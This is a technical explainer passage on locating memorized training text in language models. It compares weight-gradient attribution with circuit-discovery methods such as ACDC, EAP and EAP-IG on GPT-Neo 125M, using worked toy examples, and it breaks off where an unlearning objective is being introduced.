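# Weight gradients and circuit discovery as ways to locate memorized text in language models

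## What it means to locate memorized text in a transformer

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next word is, given the preceding text. Training on a very large collection of documents sets the model's internal numbers, and the trained model can sometimes reproduce passages from that collection word for word. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion internal numbers, had memorized at least 1% of its training data. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) reports the recovery of an entire 1,450-line source-code file from the older GPT-2.

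The model stores no copy of its training documents apart from its weights, so whatever lets it recite a passage must be in those weights. Researchers have tried to find out where, partly because some recited text is private or copyrighted, and a passage stored in a few known places might be easy to remove.

### The parts of a transformer

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. The loss used in training is a number that grows as the probability of the actual next token shrinks, and each training step slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower it. To generate text, a program picks one token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most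 probable token, so the same prompt should always give the same continuation.

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and carries one such list per position, called the residual stream, up through a stack of layers. Every layer contains several attention heads and one multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block, and each of these components takes the stream as input and adds its output back in. Apart from some rescaling, the stream at any layer is therefore the sum of the original token's numbers and everything the components below have added, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains. The output of a head in layer 1 is still present in the sum at layer 9, so components connect directly to components far above them, and a model has many more connections than components.

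An attention head computes how much to draw from each earlier position, gathers information from those positions and adds it to the stream at the current position. An MLP block works on one position at a time. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a head brings information about "Golden Gate" to the position of "Bridge", and an MLP block then combines the pieces into a representation of the landmark. The earlier words of a prompt can therefore influence the next token only through attention heads. This means a head may be necessary for a recitation only because it carries the prompt forward, without storing any of the recited text.

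The dispute centres on GPT-Neo 125M, the smallest of a family of open models trained on the Pile, a public 825-gigabyte dataset. Each of its 12 layers has 12 attention heads and an MLP block. Each head has four matrices. The query and key matrices determine which positions the head draws on, and the value and output matrices determine what it carries over from them. The MLP block has two matrices, which brings the total to 50 per layer and 600 in the model.

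### Weights and activations

The entries of these matrices are weights. After training, they stay the same for every input and at every position in the text. Activations are the numbers the model computes on the way from a particular input to its output. If a component only multiplied its input by 3, the 3 would be a weight. An input of 2 would produce an activation of 6, and an input of 5 would produce an activation of 15.

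Memorized text persists between runs, so it must be stored in the weights. But an experimenter who watches the model run sees activations. Each component produces a separate set of activations for every token in the prompt, so an experiment on activations can identify a position in the text ("the effect comes from the word *email*") as well as a component. Weights have no position in the text. Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) make this distinction in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*: experiments on the prompt's tokens show *when* in a paragraph the model uses memorized information, while the question of *where* it might be stored concerns the weights.

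No weight is reserved for one passage by design. The model uses the same 125 million weights to process a baseball trademark notice, a Wikipedia biography and a page of JavaScript. Saying that certain weights store a passage is therefore a comparative claim. It means either that these weights matter more for the passage than other weights do, or that they matter more for this passage than for other text. Studies differ in which comparison they make, and this accounts for some of the apparent disagreement between them.

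### What counts as memorized

The usual test takes a passage from the training data, gives the model its opening as a prompt and compares the greedy continuation with the real one. Carlini and colleagues call a string *s* extractable with *k* tokens of context if some *k*-token string *p* comes directly before *s* in the training data and the model, prompted with *p*, produces *s* under greedy decoding. The answer is yes or no. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, add a graded measure, the memorization score, which is the share of positions at which the generated token $g_i$ equals the true token $s_i$:

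$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[g_i = s_i]$$

Stoehr and colleagues count differently. Their "exact match" is the number of correct tokens before the first mistake.

Suppose the training data contains the invented sentence "The ferry to the island leaves from the north pier at nine every morning except Sundays", and treat each word as one token. The first six words are the prompt, and the model has to reproduce the other ten.

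| Greedy continuation | Exact match | Memorization score | Extractable with 6 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| from the north pier at nine every morning except Sundays | 10 | 1.0 | yes |
| from the north pier at nine every morning except Mondays | 9 | 0.9 | no |
| from the south pier at nine every morning except Sundays | 2 | 0.9 | no |
| from the north pier at about nine every morning except | 5 | 0.5 | no |

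The two continuations with a single wrong word have the same score but very different exact matches. In the last row, one inserted word shifts everything after it out of position, and the score drops to 0.5 even though a human reader would consider the sentence nearly right. The measures differ only for partial recitation. The two main studies of GPT-Neo 125M both require perfect recitation of 50 tokens after a 50-token prompt, so the studies' disagreement does not come from the threshold for calling a passage memorized.

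Whether memorized text can be extracted depends on the prompt as well as the model. In a sample weighted towards heavily duplicated text, Carlini and colleagues could extract 33% of sequences from a 6-billion-weight model with 50 tokens of context, and 65% with 450. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* reports that GPT-2 gives 25 correct digits of pi when prompted with "3.14159", and 824 when the prompt first supplies the opening digits of *e*.

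A model may also continue a passage correctly because the text is predictable. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 comparable passages written after its training ended. With ten-token continuations, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the unseen ones, so about 24% of the apparent memorization could be matched on text the model had never seen. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the single unseen passage behind the latter figure turned out not to be truly unseen. The ten-word continuation of the ferry sentence would therefore be poor evidence of memorization, while the 50-token threshold in the GPT-Neo work looks reasonably safe.

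The strict test can also miss memorized text. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) could not reproduce 10–20% of the sequences that earlier work had listed as memorized by Pythia, a family of open models with published training records. They suspect that tiny numerical differences between computers are the cause. Cooper and colleagues found a bigger gap when they looked at probabilities instead of greedy output. They compared *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B, with a later book by the same author. Passages covering 68.5% of the novel were more probable than anything in the later book, but passages covering only 12.3% would be likely to appear within 100,000 attempts. A model can therefore store a lot of text that it almost never outputs, so a passage that has stopped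 appearing may still be stored.

### Three meanings of "where is it stored?"

Locating memorized text can mean finding which weights changed when the model learned it. This requires copies of the model saved during training, or a controlled comparison. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) made such a comparison in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*. They trained two copies of a Pythia model further on the same data, but inserted new passages at regular intervals for only one of them. Any difference between the resulting models therefore comes from the inserted text.

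Locating memorized text can also mean finding the parts the trained model needs to recite it. The experimenter disables a component, or overwrites its activations, and checks whether the model still recites the text. How the component developed during training doesn't matter here. But some parts are necessary for all output. For example, without the final step that turns the residual stream into logits, the model can't produce any text. The result is therefore evidence about memorization only if the same intervention leaves the model's output on other text mostly unchanged.

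Locating memorized text can also mean finding which weights an engineer could change to remove it. An edit can succeed by blocking the recitation at any point. If a small change made "north" improbable after "from the", the continuation of the ferry sentence would go wrong at its third word, but a prompt that included "north" might well bring back the rest. Huang and colleagues tested existing unlearning methods with similarly altered prompts and found that the methods often left the memorized text recoverable while also making the model worse.

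A method that answers one of these questions, such as what changed during training, may not answer the others. Eichin and colleagues found that the largest training updates to Pythia's weights were in the input embeddings, the table that turns tokens into the initial lists of numbers. When they set the highest-ranking weights to zero, most of them in that table, recitation and ordinary prediction both broke down, so the embeddings gave no selective control over recitation. They concluded that the embeddings ranked high as a by-product of training, and restricted their later interventions to weights inside the layers.

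All three meanings assume that a memorized passage has its own location in the model, which Huang and colleagues doubt. In their experiments, only some tokens of a recited passage depended on the particular prompt that triggered it, and ordinary language modelling supplied the rest. For example, a model can predict "morning" after "at nine every" with little or no memory of the passage. If much of a recitation consists of such words, then part of the passage is located in the weights that the model uses for all English text.

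### Two families of methods, and a puzzle

Weight attribution computes the gradient of the loss on a memorized passage with respect to every weight. A weight's gradient is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved by a tiny amount. One backward pass gives the gradients for all weights at once, and the weights with large gradients become the candidates. The method doesn't require removing any part of the network or using a second input, although some versions contrast memorized passages with ordinary ones. Because it measures the effect of small changes to the weights, it comes closest to showing which weights to change. A natural check is to retrain only the candidates and see whether the model stops reciting the passage.

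Circuit discovery studies a model's activations without changing its weights. The experimenter chooses two similar inputs that lead to different next tokens, for instance one that leads into a memorized continuation and one that doesn't, and records the activations from both. In a step called patching, the experimenter runs the model on one input, replaces the activations on a chosen connection, or edge, between two components with those from the other input, and measures how much the output changes. The aim is to find a circuit, a small set of edges that accounts for most of the difference between the outputs for the two inputs. The circuit shows which edges the model currently relies on for inputs like those two. Because a model has so many edges, researchers often use gradients to estimate the effect of patching instead of testing each edge separately. These gradients are taken with respect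 to activations, whereas weight attribution uses gradients with respect to weights.

On GPT-Neo 125M, the two approaches seem to give opposite answers. Stoehr and colleagues, working mainly with weight gradients, describe memorization as "spread across multiple layers and model components" and report that memorized continuations withstand changes to the prompt better than other continuations do. Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, found circuits of 14 to 141 edges, between 0.04% and 0.43% of the total, and could easily disrupt recitation by patching them. They noted the contradiction and hypothesized that a compact trigger starts the recitation while the stored content is spread through the network. The two sets of findings are less opposed than this implies, because Stoehr and colleagues also identified one attention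 head as especially involved and made the model unlearn passages by adjusting just 0.1% of its weights. Percentages of weights and edges are also not directly comparable, since a single edge can carry the output of a component with many thousands of weights.

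## A small network on which the two methods disagree

Even in a network with only two weights, weight attribution and patching can rank the connections in opposite orders. The formulas for a single layer show why.

Suppose a layer multiplies its input activations $z$ by a weight matrix $W$ to produce $v = Wz$, and the rest of the model turns $v$ into a prediction with loss $L$. A forward pass computes the activations from the input to the output. A backward pass then works from the loss towards the input, and along the way it computes $g = \partial L/\partial v$, the rate at which the loss changes with each entry of $v$. The weight gradient is

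$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = g\,z^\top,$$

so the weight from input $j$ to output $i$ has the gradient $g_i z_j$. For a whole passage, these products add up over the positions.

Patching leaves $W$ alone and swaps $z$ for $z'$, the activations from a second input. The layer's output then changes by $W(z'-z)$, and the loss changes by approximately

$$\Delta L \approx g^\top W (z'-z).$$

This is a first-order estimate, which means that it treats the loss as a straight line with the slope measured at the original input.

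Both formulas contain $g$, but the patching estimate also contains $W$ and the difference between two inputs. The weight gradient needs only one input, and $W$ affects it only indirectly, through $g$. A weight of zero transmits no signal, so patching its input has no effect. Its gradient can still be large if its input activation is large and the loss is sensitive to its output.

### Two weights and four rankings

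The network computes $s = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2$, where $s$ is the logit of the memorized token minus the logit of the only other candidate token. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-s})$. The weights are $w = (3, 0.5)$, and the activations on the clean input are $h = (1, 4)$. Path 1, from $h_1$ through $w_1$, contributes 3 to $s$, and path 2, from $h_2$ through $w_2$, contributes 2. So $s = 5$, and the model gives the memorized token a probability of 99.3%.

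The slope of the loss at $s = 5$ is $-1/(1+e^5)$, or about −0.0067. Multiplying it by the two activations gives weight gradients of size 0.0067 and 0.0268, which puts $w_2$ first by a factor of four. Patching gives different answers depending on the corrupted input:

| Measure | Path 1 | Path 2 | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of weight gradient | 0.0067 | 0.0268 | path 2 |
| Size of gradient times weight | 0.0201 | 0.0134 | path 1 |
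| Fall in $s$ when patched from (0, 4) | 3 | 0 | path 1 |
| Fall in $s$ when patched from (1, 0) | 0 | 2 | path 2 |

All of these numbers are correct. For lowering the score with a small change to one weight, $w_2$ is the better choice, because reducing it by 0.1 lowers $s$ by 0.4, while the same reduction in $w_1$ lowers $s$ by only 0.1. But path 1 contributes more to the current score. If the clean and corrupted inputs have the same $h_1$, patching cannot detect path 1, however much it contributes to the score on each input.

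Gradient times weight estimates the effect of setting a weight to zero, which in this network is the same as patching in an activation of zero. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different replacement value, multiplying the gradient by the difference between a weight's values in two versions of a model. A weight-based score can therefore be brought close to a patching score by choosing what to multiply the gradient by. If one study ranks weights by gradient size alone and another ranks edges by patching, their rankings can differ without any disagreement about what the model computes.

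### Saturation

Patching path 1 from the corrupted input (0, 4) lowers $s$ from 5 to 2. The loss rises from 0.0067 to 0.1269, an increase of 0.120. The first-order estimate is the slope at the clean input times the change in $s$, which is $0.0067 \times 3 = 0.020$. This estimate is too small by a factor of six.

The model is nearly certain at $s = 5$, so the loss curve is almost flat there. The curve is about 18 times steeper at $s = 2$, but an estimate based on the clean input alone contains no information about that region. This problem, called saturation, is a particular worry for recited text, because a model that has memorized a passage is likely to be very confident about many of its tokens.

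The estimates can rank the paths correctly even when their sizes are wrong. Patching path 2 from (1, 0) raises the loss by 0.042, but the estimate is 0.013. Path 1 still ranks first, although the estimates put its effect at 1.5 times that of path 2 when the true ratio is nearly 3. Measuring $s$ instead of the loss would remove the error, because $s$ is a linear function of the activations. This helps less in a real transformer, which has many nonlinearities inside it as well as at the output.

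Integrated gradients is a standard remedy. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced it to measure how much each input feature, such as a pixel, contributes to a network's prediction. The paper illustrates the problem with the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, then stays flat. The gradient at $x = 2$ is therefore zero, and a method that uses only that gradient attributes none of the rise to $x$.

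Their solution is to average the gradient over the straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$. The credit for feature $i$ is

$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

These credits add up exactly to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. In the two-weight network, $h_1$ moves from 0 to 1 while $h_2$ stays at 4, so the score at each point on the line is $2 + 3\alpha$. The integral gives

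$$\int_0^1 \frac{3}{1+e^{2+3\alpha}}\,d\alpha = 0.120,$$

which is the true change in loss. A computer has to approximate the integral with a limited number of points. Using five equally spaced points, at $h_1 = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8$ and 1, gives 0.089. This is still too low, since the points include the flat clean end of the line but leave out the steep corrupted end. It is much better than 0.020, though.

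The literature calls this line between two inputs a "path", which is easy to confuse with a path in a circuit, meaning a route through the model's components. Points on the line may not correspond to any real text. For example, the point halfway between "Paris" and "Rome" is a list of numbers that represents neither word.

The choice of path matters too. If $F = xy$ and both inputs go from 0 to 1, the straight line gives each of them half the credit. Changing $x$ first and then $y$ gives all of it to $y$, because $F$ stays at zero until $y$ starts to change. Sundararajan and Yan's group argue for the straight line on the grounds that no other single-path method always treats interchangeable inputs equally. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews several later arguments that reach the same formula and points out that each fixes the kind of path in advance. Integrated gradients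 can therefore account for the whole change in output and still divide the credit differently from another reasonable method.

### Patching in two directions

Activation patching replaces a component's activations and measures how the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this by copying a component's activations from the prompt "The Louvre is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in" and checking how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for each component shows where in the model the difference between the prompts affects the output.

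The second prompt determines which components the map shows. With the Louvre prompt, it shows components that deal with the landmark. With an Italian translation of the Colosseum prompt, it would instead show the components that deal with language. Heimersheim and Nanda also describe patching between prompts about Angela Merkel and Joe Biden as leaders of their countries. This would miss any component that makes the answer a country, because that component does the same thing for both prompts.

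Patching can also run in either direction. Noising puts corrupted activations into a clean run and tests whether the clean ones are necessary for the behaviour. Denoising puts clean activations into a corrupted run and tests whether they are enough to restore the behaviour. The direction matters a great deal when one component can compensate for another, but it makes no difference to the change in $s$ in the two-weight network, because the two contributions add.

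Suppose the score is $s = \max(h_1, h_2)$ instead of the sum, with clean activations (1, 1) and corrupted activations (0, 0). The clean score is 1. Noising path 1 gives $\max(0, 1) = 1$, and noising path 2 also leaves the score at 1, so neither path is necessary. An experimenter who relied on these two tests would conclude that neither path matters. But denoising path 1 in the corrupted run gives $\max(1, 0) = 1$, and denoising path 2 also restores the whole score, so each path is sufficient on its own.

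With $s = \min(h_1, h_2)$ the results are reversed. Noising either path reduces the score to 0, whereas denoising only one path leaves the score unchanged because the other is still corrupted. A weak result from either method is therefore poor evidence that a component is unimportant.

Real models contain something like the max. Heimersheim and Nanda discuss backup heads, which contribute little until an experimenter disables another head and then make up for its contribution, usually only in part. In one study they cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the lost contribution, so the experimenter saw an effect of only about 30%.

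They also use an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" to explain how denoising a late component can restore a whole continuation, even if earlier components did most of the computation. An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer (a single unit of an MLP block) combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both word embeddings. Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because its saved activation already reflects the earlier layers' computation in the clean run.

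### From components to edges

Patching a component changes what every later component receives from it. To find a circuit, researchers need to know which of those connections matter, and for this they use path patching, which changes a component's output along one connection and keeps it the same everywhere else. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the effect of an edge is the difference

$$M_{\text{intact}} - M_{\text{patched}},$$

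where $M$ is whatever the experimenter measures about the output, such as a difference in logits. The first value comes from an ordinary run, and the second from a run on the same input with a replacement activation on that edge alone.

Changing only the direct connection takes several runs, because the sending head also affects the receiver through other heads. In the procedure from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), the experimenter saves the activations for both inputs, then runs the model on the original text with the sending head's output replaced by its output on the other input and all the other heads held at their original outputs. This gives the value the receiving component would have computed if only the direct connection had changed. In a last run, the experimenter sets the receiver to that value and lets the rest of the model respond.

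Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extend this to complete routes from input to output. Take a model with two blocks, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to the residual stream. Writing a separate copy of the input for every route gives

$$f_1(f_0(x_3)+x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0.$$

The experimenter can now corrupt $x_3$, which reaches the output only through both blocks, and leave the other three copies clean. But every extra block doubles the number of routes. A 12-layer transformer has 24 blocks even if all the heads in a layer count as one, which makes almost 17 million routes.

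There are far fewer edges. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 in GPT-2 small, which, like GPT-Neo 125M, has 12 layers and 144 heads. In this count, each head has three separate inputs, for its queries, keys and values. Of the edges, 31,320 go into heads, 1,014 into MLP blocks and 157 into the final output.

### Searching by removal: ACDC

Testing tens of thousands of edges by hand is impractical, so Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the process with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the whole model and works backwards from the output. At each component, it takes the incoming edges one at a time, replaces the activation on the edge with its corrupted value, and runs the model again. It then measures how much further the output probabilities have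 moved from those of the intact model, using KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. If the increase is below a chosen threshold $\tau$, the edge stays corrupted for the rest of the search. Otherwise it belongs to the circuit.

Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small tends to complete with a later year. One run selected 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. ACDC measures the effects of real interventions, so its measurements contain no error from a first-order approximation. It needs roughly one forward pass per edge for each prompt in the dataset. A search that treated each head as a single unit took 8 minutes on a data-centre GPU, but some larger searches took several hours.

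ACDC keeps edges corrupted after removing them, so the order in which it tests edges can change the circuit it finds. On the max network, it might begin by corrupting path 1. The score stays at 1, so ACDC removes that edge. Corrupting path 2 then lowers the score to 0, so ACDC keeps that edge. The resulting circuit contains only path 2, whereas testing path 2 first would have left only path 1. Conmy and colleagues found the same behaviour in a one-layer transformer they had built with two interchangeable heads, of which ACDC kept only one. A small ACDC circuit is therefore evidence that its edges can perform the task, but other edges might perform it equally well.

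The replacement values also affect the results. On two tiny transformers whose algorithms were known in advance, ACDC recovered the circuits perfectly with zeros but performed poorly with activations from corrupted inputs. On a task of completing Python documentation, zeros gave much worse results than corrupted activations. Conmy and colleagues concluded that the method was not robust, which seems fair.

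### Estimating every edge at once

Edge attribution patching, or EAP, replaces the thousands of experiments with the first-order formula. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, score an edge from component $u$ to component $v$ as

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L,$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the clean and corrupted outputs of $u$, and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of $v$. They then keep the edges with the largest absolute scores. If $v$ begins by multiplying its input by $W$, then $\nabla_v L = W^\top g$, and the score is the patching estimate from the start of this section.

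The number of passes no longer grows with the number of edges, because the edge scores reuse the same quantities. One forward pass on the corrupted input and one on the clean input give the outputs of all 157 senders in GPT-2 small: the token embeddings, the heads and the MLP blocks. A single backward pass on the clean input gives the gradients at all 445 receiving points. Each edge score is then a simple product of two lists of numbers that are already available.

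EAP's estimates are rough. On the Python documentation task, Syed and colleagues compared them with real patching and found a weak relationship, with an $R^2$ of 0.27 (a value of 1 would mean that one set of scores could be predicted perfectly from the other). EAP also tended to overestimate effects by about a factor of two. This is the opposite of the error in the saturation example, and the max network shows how it can arise. If the clean activations are changed to (1, 0.9), the estimate based on the slope at that point is that setting path 1 to zero would lower the score by 1. The score actually falls by only 0.1, because the maximum is then path 2's value of 0.9.

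EAP still matched circuits that researchers had found by hand better than ACDC did on two of the three tasks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) attributes this to ranking, because choosing a circuit requires putting the right edges near the top but doesn't require knowing their exact effects. This explanation is reasonable, but it implies that an EAP score shouldn't be read as a measurement of how much an edge contributes. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) warns that a linear estimate can miss interactions between components altogether. Syed and colleagues recommend using EAP to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest.

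### EAP with integrated gradients

EAP fails completely when the gradient at the clean input is zero. This always happens if the experimenter measures KL divergence from the model's normal output, since the divergence is at its minimum, zero, before anything has changed. Hanna and colleagues therefore combined EAP with integrated gradients. Their version, EAP-IG, scores an edge as

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial L\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z-z')\big)}{\partial z_v},$$

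where $z$ and $z'$ without subscripts are the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, and $\partial z_v$ refers to the input of $v$. The method mixes the two prompts in $m$ different proportions, computes the gradient for each mixture, and averages. Hanna and colleagues found $m = 5$ sufficient, which makes EAP-IG up to five times as slow as EAP and still far cheaper than testing edges separately. Lasy and colleagues used the same setting for memorized text.

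The mixing happens at the model's input, not on the edge itself. In the two-weight network, the activations moved in a straight line, so the integral gave the exact change in loss. In a transformer, the embeddings move in a straight line, but the activations several layers up generally don't. The completeness guarantee therefore doesn't hold for the edge scores, even with very many steps. A similar method that interpolates each component's activations performed about as well in Hanna and colleagues' comparison, but the compute it needs grows with the model's depth.

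To find out whether EAP-IG actually produces better circuits, they tested their faithfulness. The test leaves the edges in the circuit clean, or as clean as the components feeding them allow, and corrupts all the others. If the intact model scores $b$ on the clean input and $b'$ on the corrupted one, and the circuit scores $m$ (now a performance score, not the number of steps), then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m-b'}{b-b'}.$$

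A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit preserves the whole difference in score between the two inputs. The result therefore depends on which inputs are compared. Suppose the circuit in the two-weight network contains only path 1. With corrupted activations of (0, 0), the clean score is 5, the corrupted score is 0 and the circuit's score is 3, so its faithfulness is 0.6. With corrupted activations of (0, 4), path 2 contributes 2 in every run, so the corrupted score is 2, the circuit's score is 5 and its faithfulness is 1.

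Hanna and colleagues tested both methods on six tasks with GPT-2 small, and EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's when both used the task's own metric. The biggest differences were on language tasks such as subject-verb agreement, where EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 edges contained heads with no incoming edges, and removing those heads left the circuits empty. But on a task where the model must work out who received an object in a sentence about two people, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits based on real patching quickly passed 0.8. EAP-IG can therefore still miss edges that direct experiments would find.

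The reason EAP-IG improves on EAP is less clear. The errors in its estimates were not consistently smaller than EAP's, but its scores correlated better with those from real patching, at above 0.8 on every task. When Hanna and colleagues ranked all the edges, EAP's order was closer to the real one. EAP-IG ranked more accurately among roughly the top 50 edges, where mistakes do the most damage to a small circuit.

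### Weights against edges

Stoehr and colleagues rank weights, while Lasy and colleagues rank edges, and there is no simple way to convert between the two rankings. Calling this a difference between gradients and patching would be misleading, because a single backward pass on a memorized passage could supply both the weight gradients and the activation gradients for EAP.

This is partly because many edges use the same weights. In GPT-Neo 125M, a head with nine layers below it can receive 118 edges into its queries, one from the token embeddings and one from each earlier head and MLP block. All of them pass through the same query matrix, which has 49,152 weights. Large gradients on those weights can't be used to tell which of the 118 edges is responsible.

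An edge score is also a sum over many weights. The first-order estimate for a layer is $\sum_{i,j} g_i W_{ij}(z'_j - z_j)$, and its positive and negative terms can cancel. An edge can therefore score near zero even though changing any one of several weights would affect the output. An edge into an MLP block also leads first into a matrix of about 2.4 million weights, nearly 2% of the model. So we can infer very little from a 14-edge circuit alone about how many weights hold the text.

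## Weight gradients on GPT-Neo 125M

Stoehr and colleagues compared the weight gradients that memorized and non-memorized paragraphs produce in GPT-Neo 125M, then retrained only the weights with the largest gradients to see whether the model would stop reciting memorized paragraphs. They also examined one attention head closely and included a small patching experiment in an appendix.

### The paragraphs

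The text comes from a 570-gigabyte version of the Pile that Carlini and colleagues had prepared, with a count of how often each sampled paragraph occurs. A "paragraph" here is any run of 100 tokens, so it can start in the middle of a sentence. Stoehr's group removed paragraphs with very frequent keywords such as "copyright", "license" and "TripAdvisor", along with those in which fewer than half the tokens were distinct. This left 13,450 paragraphs, the most frequent of which occurs 40,382 times. (They give the size of the original sample as 10,000, which must be a slip or only part of the total.)

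The model received the first 50 tokens of each paragraph as a prompt. It reproduced all 50 remaining tokens correctly for 442 paragraphs, about 3.3%, which form the memorized set. The non-memorized set contains the 12,422 paragraphs on which the model produced at most 10 correct tokens before its first mistake. The other 586 paragraphs belong to neither set.

This gives two clearly separated groups, but they differ in more than memorization. The five memorized paragraphs that the paper prints are two newsletter sign-up forms, the Major League Baseball trademark notice and two pieces of web-page code, all boilerplate that websites repeat on many pages. The non-memorized paragraphs also come from the training data, and there is no third group of equally formulaic text that the model never saw. A difference between the two groups could therefore reflect either memorization or how predictable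 boilerplate is.

### One number per matrix

For each paragraph, the loss is the average of $-\log p$ over the last 50 tokens, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct token. To turn millions of weight gradients into something a person can look at, Stoehr and colleagues took the largest absolute value in each matrix:

$$\text{score}_{l,c} = \max_d \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_{l,c,d}}\right|$$

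Here $l$ is the layer, $c$ is one of the 50 matrices in that layer, and $d$ runs over the weights in the matrix. The result is a map of 600 scores. They made one map from 50 memorized paragraphs and another from 50 non-memorized ones.

The maximum gradient is a convenient summary of a matrix, but it doesn't show how many of the weights have large gradients. Suppose the four weights in matrix A have gradients of 0.9, 0, 0 and 0, while all four in matrix B have gradients of 0.8. A has the higher maximum, but moving every weight by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the loss would increase the loss by 0.009 through A and by 0.032 through B. B is therefore the better choice if the aim is to find where a passage could be changed.

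Matrix size also matters, because an MLP matrix in this model has 48 times as many weights as one of a head's matrices and so has many more chances to contain an extreme value. This should favour the MLP blocks, which makes it more striking that a head's matrix scored highest. A weight's gradient is the product of an input activation and the sensitivity of the output, so one unusually large activation is enough to raise the score of a whole matrix.

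Taking absolute values also discards the gradient's sign. Some cancellation happens before that step, because the gradient for a paragraph is an average over 50 predictions. If raising a weight makes one word of the trademark notice more probable and another less probable, the two effects can cancel and make the weight look unimportant even though both words depend on it.

### Smaller gradients, but a larger share in the lower layers

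Stoehr's group describe the difference between the two maps in several ways, some of which seem to contradict each other. In the abstract, they describe the gradients of memorized paragraphs as "larger in lower model layers" than those of non-memorized ones. In the caption for the maps, they associate memorized paragraphs with "lower absolute gradients in lower layers". In the conclusion, they write that gradients flow "more in lower layers" for memorized text and "more in higher layers" for the rest.

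An appendix figure settles the matter, because it gives a gradient total for each layer. It also includes the partly memorized paragraphs, in two groups. Adding up the layer totals gives the following, with layers numbered from 0:

| Correct tokens before first mistake | Whole model | Layers 0–5 | Layers 6–11 | Share in layers 0–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 53.01 | 15.54 | 37.47 | 29% |
| 11–29 | 27.14 | 10.83 | 16.30 | 40% |
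| 30–49 | 14.30 | 7.67 | 6.64 | 54% |
| 50 | 9.71 | 5.70 | 4.01 | 59% |

Memorized text has smaller gradients than non-memorized text in every layer, so the caption is right about absolute size. The abstract is right only if "larger" means a larger share of the total. Later researchers have mostly repeated the abstract's version. For example, *Guess or Recall?* (2025) reports the finding that memorized samples have larger gradients in the lower layers.

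The table also suggests that memorized text differs mainly in lacking a gradient peak in the upper layers, not in having larger gradients in the lower ones. Its gradient is smaller than that of non-memorized text in both halves of the model, by 63% in the lower half and 89% in the upper half. For non-memorized paragraphs, layers 6 to 8 account for just over half of the total, and layer 6 alone contributes 12.06. For memorized paragraphs, layer 6 contributes only 1.10, and layer 1 has the highest total, at 1.51.

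The gradients are smaller overall because the loss saturates. It is almost flat where the model predicts text confidently, so such text produces small gradients throughout. Stoehr and colleagues expected this part of the result.

Confidence alone can't explain the change in shares if it shrinks all gradients by the same factor. But the loss also comes from different sources in the two groups. On a non-memorized paragraph, much of it comes from words that the model gets wrong. On a memorized paragraph, the model ranks the correct word first at every position, so the loss comes from the probability it still gives to alternatives. These two sources of loss could easily depend on different layers, whether or not the text is memorized. The smooth change across the four groups doesn't rule this out, since confidence presumably rises with the number of correct tokens. A better comparison would use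 paragraphs on which the model is equally confident, only some of which it has memorized.

The layer pattern is therefore a real difference between the two groups. It doesn't depend entirely on the use of maxima, since an appendix chart of summed gradients shows the same tendency. But it is weak evidence that the lower layers store the text.

### An objective for unlearning

To look for weights that matter specifically for memorized text, the researchers combined both groups in a single objective. They adapted it from work on image classifiers by Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, who concluded that memorization of unusual training images depends on a small set of neurons in various layers. For language, the quantity to minimize is

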